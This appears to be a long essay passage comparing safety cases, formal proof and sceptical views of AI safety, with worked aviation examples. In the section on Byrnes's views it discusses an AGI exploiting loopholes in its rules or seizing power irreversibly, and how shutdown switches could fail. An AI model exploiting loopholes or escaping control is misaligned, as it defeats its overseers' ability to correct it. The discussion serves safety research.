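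Aviation regulators take the same view of safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge the safety of a program without knowing what it controls. By this standard, certifying a language model on its own would be like certifying an autopilot without knowing what vehicle it would control.

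Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Software lacks the limits that physical materials impose on engineers, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe considers generative AI the most extreme example. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe would choose a simpler model or no AI at all.

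This advice suits a power station, but it is less helpful for dangers that are much the same wherever people use the model. A model that could teach a novice to make a biological weapon would be dangerous in almost any product. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible to plan for the worst case when a model's uses are unknown, as AI companies appeared to do in their commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nobody explained how the companies had chosen their worst cases. They would also study representative everyday uses, because a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people face it.

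### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something like a test result that establishes a fact, and an argument as an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, which allows only five kinds of step in an argument. A step can make a vague claim precise, replace one claim with another, split a claim into parts, calculate one claim from others, or attach evidence. If the smaller claims are true, the larger one should follow with certainty. For the train in the first section, "no passenger door is open while the train moves" splits into twenty claims, one for each door. The split is valid only if the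 train has no other passenger doors, and the argument must include this condition as a separate claim.

The author must also separate what somebody measured from what it means. "The sensor read 'closed' in all 10,000 trials" is a measured claim, but the useful claim is that the door is closed whenever the sensor reads "closed". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of how the sensor works, and that step can contain mistakes that are easy to miss.

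Assurance 2.0 uses *defeaters* to find such mistakes. These are doubts that anyone can attach to any part of the case. For the train in Essex, a good defeater would have been "the safety circuit follows a rod in the drive, and the rod may come loose from the door". The builders would then have had to refute the doubt, change the design or accept a stated risk. Refuted doubts stay on record so that later reviewers can see the answers. A finished argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. This is a demanding standard, but it depends on what the reviewers can imagine.

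The case ends with a judgement of how safe the system is and how sure the assessors are of that. They might conclude with 95% confidence, for example, that a critical failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a low rate by watching a single system run. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that developers can't achieve it by trying harder with everyday methods, and that critical systems need different methods from the start.

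### A language model that drafts discharge notes

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge notes, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which medicines to take. A hospital doctor reads and signs each draft. The table shows how far each of the eight steps can be carried out today.

| Step | What it involves here | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
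| 1. Environment | Wards, records, tired doctors, readers of the notes | Yes, for the hospital |
| 2. System requirements | The note gives the diagnosis, treatment and current medicines | Yes, for the hospital |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Ways in which a note could lead to harm | Yes, for the hospital |
| 4. Safety requirements | Medicines and doses match the doctors' final decisions; a tolerable error rate | Yes, though people may disagree about the rate |
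| 5. Requirements validation | Doctors, pharmacists and patients look for gaps | Yes, but the hospital must repeat it as the model and its use change |
| 6. Specification | How the software turns a record into a note | Not for the model, because its behaviour is learned |
| 7. Verification | Showing that the software meets the safety requirements | Not with high confidence for the model; yes for ordinary code around it |
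| 8. Safety case | The argument for using the system on these wards | Only a weak one, unless other parts make up for the model |

The model's maker can't do the first five steps, because it doesn't know the hospital's wards, records or staff. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the special difficulty of general-purpose models. The difficulty mostly goes away once somebody chooses a use, but then the work falls to the hospital or whoever builds the product. They need to know what the model's maker can truthfully claim about it.

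Leveson's method can guide the search for hazards. One important action of the system is telling the patient to take a medicine. The note could list a drug that the ward had stopped, or leave out one that the patient still needs. It could reach the family doctor after she has renewed the old prescription. It could also omit the end date of a five-day course, so that the patient keeps taking the drug for months. Only some of these errors are the kind of invention that people usually worry about with language models, since the late note, for example, might be accurate.

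The next step is to find possible causes for each error. The ward may have changed the prescription after the model wrote its draft, or the doctor may have signed without reading because the last two hundred drafts had been fine. The doctor's signature is a weak safeguard if nobody has planned for that kind of complacency. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, much of the press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her conduct as the probable cause but, as Dobbe recounts, they also blamed the company for poor oversight and for doing too little about operators who grow complacent.

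Other reasons lie in the software around the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models to help with safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents produced by different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A hospital could easily have all three problems, and it can look for them now without understanding how the model works internally.

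Steps 6 and 7 pose a different difficulty, which choosing a use doesn't remove. Nobody can write down how the model gets from a patient's record to a sentence about aspirin, so nobody can check that process against a specification. That leaves tests from the outside, such as random testing and red-teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby think provide very low confidence. They would put well-understood components around the model. A simple program might compare every medicine and dose in the draft with the prescription record, although it wouldn't detect a misleading account of the patient's illness.

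Weak tests make for a weak safety case at step 8. Suppose that the hospital checks 1,000 drafts and finds no wrong doses. Assurance 2.0 asks how well this evidence, E, would also fit if the claim, C, were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. To keep the sums simple, assume that the system gets a dose wrong either once in 10,000 notes, which the hospital would accept, or once in 1,000, which it would not. The better system would produce a clean result about 90% of the time, and the worse one about 37% of the time. The result is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with the better system. Somebody who started with even odds should now be about 71% sure of having it, which is not much to show for 1,000 checks.

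Even this evidence can go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many products depend on models owned by another company, which may change them without notice. The hospital's 1,000 checks would then apply to a model it no longer uses.

### The reply from the advocates of proof

Advocates of proof can answer that a safety case may persuade people without being true. A company that wants to release a product has an incentive to find its own case convincing, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in this kind of work. The danger grows if an AI system helps write the case, because nobody can check a persuasive argument as mechanically as a proof.

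They can also cite the *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, which found that methods for managing the risks of general-purpose AI lack the quantitative estimates and guarantees that other safety-critical fields have. Dobbe quotes this finding as a reason to look beyond the model, but it is just as good a reason to work on guarantees. A regulator comparing two well-written safety cases may find it hard to tell which system is safer if neither includes a proven limit on failure.

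Safety engineers have their own doubts about numbers. Leveson says that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, describe a weakness in the usual calculation. The analyst lists every possible harmful event i, estimates its yearly frequency fᵢ and its consequences cᵢ, and adds up the products:

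R = Σ fᵢcᵢ.

An event missing from the list adds nothing to R, so the total risk comes out too low however accurate the other estimates are. Gutfraind and Bier consider a complete list impractical for systems built on language models, especially when attackers adapt to the defences.

Guaranteed safe AI can avoid part of this problem, because a proven limit on a listed harm can cover causes that nobody listed. It doesn't cover harms that nobody listed. For example, if the tank's limit of 2 °C per burst is right, it covers every cause of extra heating, but it doesn't protect against the frozen pipe.

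Bloomfield and Rushby accept proof where it is possible. They consider it stronger in principle than statistical testing, provided that doubts about its assumptions have been dealt with. They also prefer a firm physical argument to a calculation. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than an estimate that a meltdown is very unlikely to arrange the material in a way that would cause such an explosion.

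Supporters of the whole process can also demand more than paperwork. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, because a record of good practices is convincing only if the practices work. Proof can supply some of that evidence, but it can't supply the value of ε, the probability that the world model is wrong. Somebody has to justify that value with evidence and answer doubts about it, and that argument would be a safety case.

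## The view that the lessons do not reach general-purpose AI

Advocates of proof and advocates of the whole safety process both assume that somebody can describe what an AI system should do and where it will operate. That is possible for a heated tank, and mostly possible for a hospital's discharge notes. The sceptics doubt that it is possible for a system meant to take on almost any task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, but they draw very different conclusions from this doubt.

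### An AI that founds a company

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for years that AI developers should do what other engineers do. In 2021 he said that people worried about human extinction from AI had rejected other fields' safety practices wholesale, and he called this one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. In 2022 he urged the field to "sit down and actually write a damn specification", which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable there.

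Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), is one of the people Achiam was criticising. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he draws on his time at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects but saw how the teams approached them.

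They knew exactly what each part had to do. A sensor might have to measure a quantity X every Y milliseconds, with noise no greater than Z and drift no greater than W, within a stated range of conditions. They also had a theory for predicting the device's performance from the tolerances of its components. They designed tests to produce many measurements as well as a pass or fail, because a mismatch with the theory could reveal something it had left out.

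Suppose somebody wants an AI to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had yet to invent it. An AI in his position would pursue plans its makers couldn't imagine, using methods that didn't exist when they built it, and would make decisions too fast for people to check. Byrnes argues that such an AI would be worth so much because nobody could specify in advance what it should do.

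### The letter and the spirit of a rule

An obvious reply is that the specification only has to rule things out, not say how to run Amazon. The train-door specification worked this way, and so does the law for human founders. Byrnes answers that if an AI obeys the letter of its prohibitions, a clever system trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list. If it obeys their spirit, the long list is pointless, because the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys the spirit of either 300 pages or that one rule, and Byrnes sees no reason why the 300 pages would be easier.

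This is a strong argument about getting a system to obey, but a weaker one against writing the rules down. People disagree about what is bad, so even a system that sincerely followed the one-line rule would need somebody to decide, for example, how many wrong doses are tolerable in a thousand discharge notes. Written rules also give outsiders something to check the system against. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that AI companies already write very long specifications of how their models should behave, which grow as the models improve. Byrnes expects AGI to be different, and experience with today's models can't settle whether he is right.

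Other readers looked for something easier to specify than good conduct. One brought up Leveson's methods, in which engineers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent if lightning must never strike a device. Another suggested limiting the electricity and computing power an AI can use, and building a switch, isolated from any network, to cut the power to its data centre.

The switch is probably the best answer to Byrnes. Engineers can specify and test it without knowing anything about the AI's business plans, and the AI cannot keep a computer running without power by reinterpreting a rule. The switch is a guard, but somebody has to decide to use it in time, which is hard if the AI's harmful decisions look like good business. It also does nothing about copies of the AI running elsewhere.

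Another proposal is to rely on the many AIs in a data centre to catch the one in a thousand that misbehaves. This works only if they don't all go wrong together, and copies of one model are likely to share its faults, as Leveson warns about copies of a program.

### The least that safety would require

Byrnes calls the practices of this kind of engineering the "bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation, and he does not conclude that AI can do without them. The solar probe's builders could test their sensor against heat and radiation, but not in the Sun's atmosphere, where it had to work on arrival, and did. Similarly, AGIs would have to behave well the first time they had a chance to take power irreversibly, and no earlier test could fully reproduce that situation.

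Byrnes therefore thinks that AGI needs a kind of rigour that nobody knows how to apply to it, and admits that he has no solution. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions. He also thinks Achiam's criticism is partly right, but should be aimed at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. He believes they have neither the culture nor the time for such work.

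Many people hope to avoid the problem by improving AI gradually and fixing faults as they appear. Byrnes replies that a system can be reliable without being robust. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track might work 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. A reader proposed making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes answered that this was better than nothing but was still like making the car reliable on the indoor track. Engineers can predict how the car will perform in the rain only if they understand it well enough.

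Byrnes compares gradual progress to testing whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, and so on. The comparison assumes that the disaster gives no warning and is irreversible. Small steps are more useful when small failures come before large ones, or when measurements from each step support a theory that predicts the next. Byrnes's former colleagues had such a theory for their sensor, but AI developers don't have one for AGI.

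### What the proof for a Mars lander covered

Andrew Dickson objects to proof in particular, arguing that a proof concerns a system of symbols, while the harm people worry about happens in the physical world. Nora Ammann quotes his main points and replies to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would run as designed and not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the physical process of landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software.

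By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

He expects the worst threats from AI to be much harder to model than a landing. He thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require a physical simulation of the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a chatbot's answer might reach anyone, and even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. And even if someone proved that a design for a DNA synthesiser was safe, a buyer would still have to check that the actual machine matched the design, with no defects or hidden back doors.

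Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he thinks the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If overcoming them takes a superintelligent AI, the help will arrive too late.

Ammann's main answer is that a model can err on the side of safety without being exact, as the tank's did. She adds that a model often needs to describe only one level of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model. Three springs added to the simulation represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. But, as Ammann acknowledges, the springs have no proven limit on their error, so the robot shows that simple models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee. For the machine on the bench, she suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, provided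 that people can also trust the hardware. She also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least makes them explicit.

Some systems are hard to capture even in a cautious model. One reader asked Ammann how anybody could model human psychology well enough to show that an AI would not exploit it. Another, building on her idea of restricting an AI to a one-bit answer, suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and limiting the AI's answers accordingly, but added that nobody knows a good value for N.

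### Did Dickson attack the right claims?

Ammann complains that Dickson's essay offers only a choice between rough estimates and certainty, and leaves out proven limits on the probability of failure. Another reader objects that Dickson treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as the more extreme one by Tegmark and Omohundro.

That is a reasonable defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but it works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro. Replying to a similar criticism, Omohundro wrote that they "certainly weren't proposing" a system to work out which DNA is safe for humans. He said experts, perhaps on a biosafety board, would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that an AI couldn't make the synthesiser produce anything else. Yet in their paper, he and Tegmark made the stronger claim that the critics objected to, writing that design software would refuse to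 produce anything not provably safe for humans.

The list is far more practical. Much of the proof would concern software, where Dickson agrees that proof works, although Omohundro also wants protection against physical tampering. But the board would then have to make the biological judgement, and a strict list would block harmless new research along with new weapons.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

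Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool used by about a million developers, which tries many inputs to find one that breaks a property the software should always have. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise more than it can deliver. He describes four levels, with a gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation, but he would still need to be convinced that the world model matches reality, so the proof only moves the problem to the world model. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

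For a DNA synthesiser, this might mean asking who could order a dangerous sequence, how they might get round the screening, and which of those routes customer checks would block. Nobody would need a theory of how DNA affects the body to start.

Omohundro replies that engineers in every field already cope with a complicated world by simplifying it. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that strongly guarantee their chips will behave as intended. Security engineers similarly work from a model of what an attacker can do. If attackers can reach a system only through its intended digital channels, proofs about the software are enough.

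Moving a problem can be real progress. An engineer with a thermometer can investigate whether one burst of heating ever adds more than 2 °C, whereas "is this AI safe?" is too vague to investigate. But attackers can look for whatever the formal model leaves out. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). In this attack, a program accesses computer memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker uses only digital channels, but the weakness is electrical, so a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would miss it. Omohundro thinks a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's physics.

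Hatfield-Dodds could say that the problem has then moved again, but his own method, threat modelling, has the same weakness. A team that had never thought of Rowhammer wouldn't include it in a threat model either. Threat modelling is quicker to start and covers more of the world, while a formal model makes its assumptions easier to find and dispute. A developer could reasonably start with threat modelling and use formal models for the parts that are simple enough.

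### Why nobody proposes to verify the whole model

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the inner workings of a language model are far beyond the reach of verification tools. Even a small one has a few billion adjustable numbers. A basic method of verification tracks the range in which each quantity must lie, and those ranges quickly become too wide. Omohundro gives a very simple example. Take

f(x) = x − x, with x anywhere between 0 and 1.

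If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But a program that doesn't track that the two x's are the same number has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it reports a range from −1 to 1. In a large network, these overestimates can build up until the final range is too wide to be useful. Better methods track how quantities are related, but the computation they need can grow very fast.

Omohundro and Ammann largely agree with Hatfield-Dodds about this. They want guarantees from a gatekeeper that checks what the AI proposes to do, so people would not need to understand the AI itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) prefers to have neural networks write verified code, which people would then use in place of the networks.

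Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. People would still use learned models for those tasks, and somebody would have to deal with the risks. He also doubts that AI can remain a mere tool, because anyone can ask a tool which action would be best, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat. This danger is one reason Omohundro wants the surrounding hardware and infrastructure to block actions that lack a proof.

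### A bet on a lock

One of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it. A researcher who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins unless, by the end of 2026, there is a lock with a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, and its makers have produced at least three consistent copies. If such a lock exists, experts will have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it, with access to its design.

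At these stakes, the bet makes sense for Hatfield-Dodds only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning. His opponent later put the lock's chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. Like the cancelled ARIA call, the lack of projects is better evidence of how few people have tried than of whether it can be done.

Readers discussing the terms asked whether picking would include using a purpose-built device that worked in some unexpected way, or an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. One said that any specification would have unforeseen holes. Omohundro suggested a design that would stop many such devices. It separates the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing within a picker's reach reveals the right pattern. But a lock is much simpler than a biology laboratory, and Hatfield-Dodds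 challenged readers to write a specification for a laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research.

### Where the sceptics part company

All three sceptics think the main difficulty is the gap between what people can write down and what happens in the world. Many supporters of formal methods agree. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by one such supporter, argues that proofs do not close the gap between a specification and the world. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for AI infrastructure but accepts that it cannot remove every risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, offers some evidence of how hard specifications are to write. It found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a system could come with a valid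 proof of the wrong property.

The sceptics differ over what to do instead. Hatfield-Dodds wants to extend today's tests and experiments and to add formal verification wherever it works. He declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, although he supports the research as one of several approaches. He calls safety "a system property" that includes the social surroundings, and he recommends Leveson's work, which puts him close to the advocates of the whole safety process. Dickson expects self-driving cars and drones to improve steadily, partly through proof, but wants people to look for other answers to the gravest threats. OpenAI's policy is also to learn gradually. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science of learning from "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive systems and studying what happens.

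Byrnes thinks this will fail when it matters most. He and Hatfield-Dodds both want high assurance before anyone develops or deploys an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether better versions of today's methods can provide it. Better versions might be enough if the first dangerous systems closely resemble the ones people have already tested. Byrnes expects them to be hugely different, and in that case a long record of safe releases would be weak evidence of safety.

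The survey offers some support for relying on checks at run time, the only approach it found in demonstrated commercial use. But the guarantees it found for such checks extend only one or a few steps ahead, and in one study, blocking most of an AI agent's unsafe actions did not reliably make the agent complete its task safely. Looking one step ahead is enough for the heated tank because a backup can always bring the temperature down. It is much harder to say what the backup would be for a company that an AI had been running for years.

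## What made airliners safe

Supporters of formal proof and supporters of the whole safety process both cite airliners as an example. A good part of the improvement in airliner safety came before aircraft had any flight-control software to prove correct. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* reports that commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969.

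### Half the risk every decade

Official figures for US airlines appear in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*. They cover only a few years before 1990 and every year from then until 2010. Grouped by decade, they give these rates:

| Decade | Years counted | Fatal accidents | Flight hours (millions) | Fatal accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1965 | 9 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
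| 1970s | 1970, 1975 | 11 | 12.1 | 0.91 |
| 1980s | 1980, 1985 | 8 | 15.8 | 0.51 |
| 1990s | All ten | 34 | 139.6 | 0.24 |
| 2000s | All ten | 23 | 185.1 | 0.12 |

The rate roughly halved each decade, though the early rows are based on very few accidents (one in 1980 and seven in 1985). The last row includes the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. A 1997 rule change added smaller aircraft to the count.

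The worldwide trend is similar. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculates that the risk of dying per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22 (MIT News, *Study*). The exact level depends on what people count. For 2025, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reported four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*), while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight.

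### Where the billion hours comes from

Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces this figure to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents, which left one in ten million hours for all those faults together. Checking this total hazard by hazard was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred system failures capable of destroying it, and gave each an equal share:

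10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first number is fairly close to the US rate for 1965. The hundred was an assumption made to save work. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same number, as part of a scale that requires worse failures to be rarer.

| Severity of failure | Effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
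| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Under a separate design rule for the last row, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. With rare exceptions, the rule applies even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely.

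The FAA stresses that these numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and a calculation shows why. Large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). If every jet had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly as likely as the limit allows, about eight jets would crash each year from system faults alone, twice the number of fatal accidents from all causes that ICAO counted. Real aircraft must do considerably better than the target, so the target alone can't explain the safety record.

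For hardware, engineers can reach such numbers by combining measurable rates. Before a twin-engined airliner may fly routes up to three hours from an airport, its engines must have a record of shutting down no more than about once in 50,000 engine hours, which airlines can check from experience. With two engines, the first failure comes about once in 25,000 flight hours. The chance that the other engine then fails within three hours is 3 in 50,000. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 double failures in a billion flight hours, and modern engines are much more reliable than the threshold requires. But the multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently, and a single cause can disable both. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an Airbus over New York, and the crew had to land on the Hudson River.

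### Why nobody can test for it

Software doesn't wear out. Its failure rate depends on how often the outside world presents it with a situation that it handles wrongly. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To show with 99% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 1% chance of surviving it:

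T = −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 525,000 years to complete the test. The jets in Boeing's statistics have flown a total of 1.97 billion hours since 1959, less than half of what the test requires, and they didn't all run the same software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined possible ways around this problem. Its target was ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

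Another possibility is to fix each fault as it appears and predict the reliability of the repaired program from the trend. This is Braman's "fly-fix-fly" applied to software. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

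Building several versions of the program and taking a majority vote of their outputs looks more promising. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion per run. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. This calculation does not hold if the failures are not independent, because the versions might then fail together almost as often as each fails alone.

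Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even a result that supported the assumption would have shown little about very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli point out that versions which fail together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a hundred years of testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the software reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

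### Judging the process instead

Regulators responded by controlling how manufacturers develop software. The FAA explains that designers used to find mistakes by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly. Complex systems have too many states for that, so manufacturers follow a disciplined process meant to minimise mistakes, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The accepted guide for software is DO-178, an industry standard from the early 1980s whose current version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011.

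DO-178 assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, and level D, for minor ones, has 26. Much of the work is tracing each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers also trace the links backwards, so that the aircraft contains no code without a reason to be there. At level A, someone other than the person who did the work must carry out many of the checks.

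Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Consider a simplified version of the thrust-reverser rule from the wet-runway accident that Leveson and Thomas describe: unlock the reversers if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels carry weight or they are spinning. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

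| Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Unlocked |
| No | Yes | No | Locked |
| Yes | No | No | Locked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Unlocked |

The first two tests differ only in the lever, the first and third only in the weight, and the last two only in the spinning. With twenty conditions, an engineer might need only 21 tests instead of about a million.

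In the third test, the plane lands on a wet runway. The thrust reversers stay locked, and the software passes because it is required to keep them locked in this situation. Measuring test coverage can reveal code that nobody tested, but it can't show that a requirement is wrong.

Regulators treat meeting all 71 objectives of DO-178 as sufficient for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The objectives require a demanding process but don't assign the software a failure rate, and nobody has shown by measurement that the process limits failures to one in a billion hours. The main evidence that it works is the safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby found that no accident of a modern aircraft came from failed verification, although little of that verification was formal.

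That finding concerns accidents, and some coding errors still get through verification. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 left powered for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current electricity, because a counter in the software of its generator control units would overflow. A counter that ticks every hundredth of a second reaches 2³¹ after about 248 days. All the units ran the same software, so they could shut down together. Verification had missed the fault, but Boeing found it in laboratory testing after certification, and a maintenance rule had airlines switch the power off and on at intervals to prevent the overflow. These measures kept the error from hurting anyone.

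### Where proof came in

Proof is well suited to catching errors like an overflowing counter. In 2003 a French research team used its analysis program, Astrée, on the 132,000 lines of primary flight-control software in the Airbus A340. Astrée proved that the software could never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside its allotted memory. Like the model of the heated tank, Astrée over-approximates, so it can raise false alarms, and the team had to refine it until none remained. Airbus later used Astrée for the A380, and also replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for some of that aircraft's software.

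DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, established how formal methods could be used in certification. A manufacturer may use proof instead of some reviews and tests if it justifies the method and states its assumptions. It must still run tests on the actual computer, which the proof assumes works correctly. Airbus was already using formal tools by then, so the supplement partly codified existing practice.

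These proofs concern code. Proofs about ACAS X, the successor to the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, go further and cover the movement of the aircraft. Its designers described how aircraft tend to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer worked out the best advice for a vast number of situations. The resulting table is too large for anyone to check by reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities proved the conditions under which advice is safe, then compared the table with those conditions.

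The theorem has to establish when ACAS X's advice is safe, as a simplified case shows. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and safety requires them to be more than 100 feet apart vertically whenever they are within 500 feet horizontally. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second every second, reaching the full rate of climb after about three seconds and 39 feet. If the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in 25 seconds, the pilot has about 17 seconds to climb at the full rate. The aircraft climbs about 460 feet in total, so the advice is safe. If they will come that close in ten seconds, it climbs only 86 feet, so the advice comes too late.

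The researchers proved general conditions of this kind and found situations in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that violated them. A pilot who followed that advice could still pass dangerously close to the other aircraft. Not every violation was a mistake, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. The researchers also worked out when later advice could still keep the aircraft safely apart, much as the tank's verifier checks that its backup can still work. This is probably aviation's best example of what advocates of proof want. The researchers used an explicit world model to check a table too large to inspect by hand, and they found counterexamples while the system was still in development.

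The theorem assumes that the pilot obeys and, in its basic form, that the other aircraft flies straight. Both assumptions failed in a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. The older warning system told a Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the other crew, who were following their own system's warning. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

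### The Boeing 737 MAX

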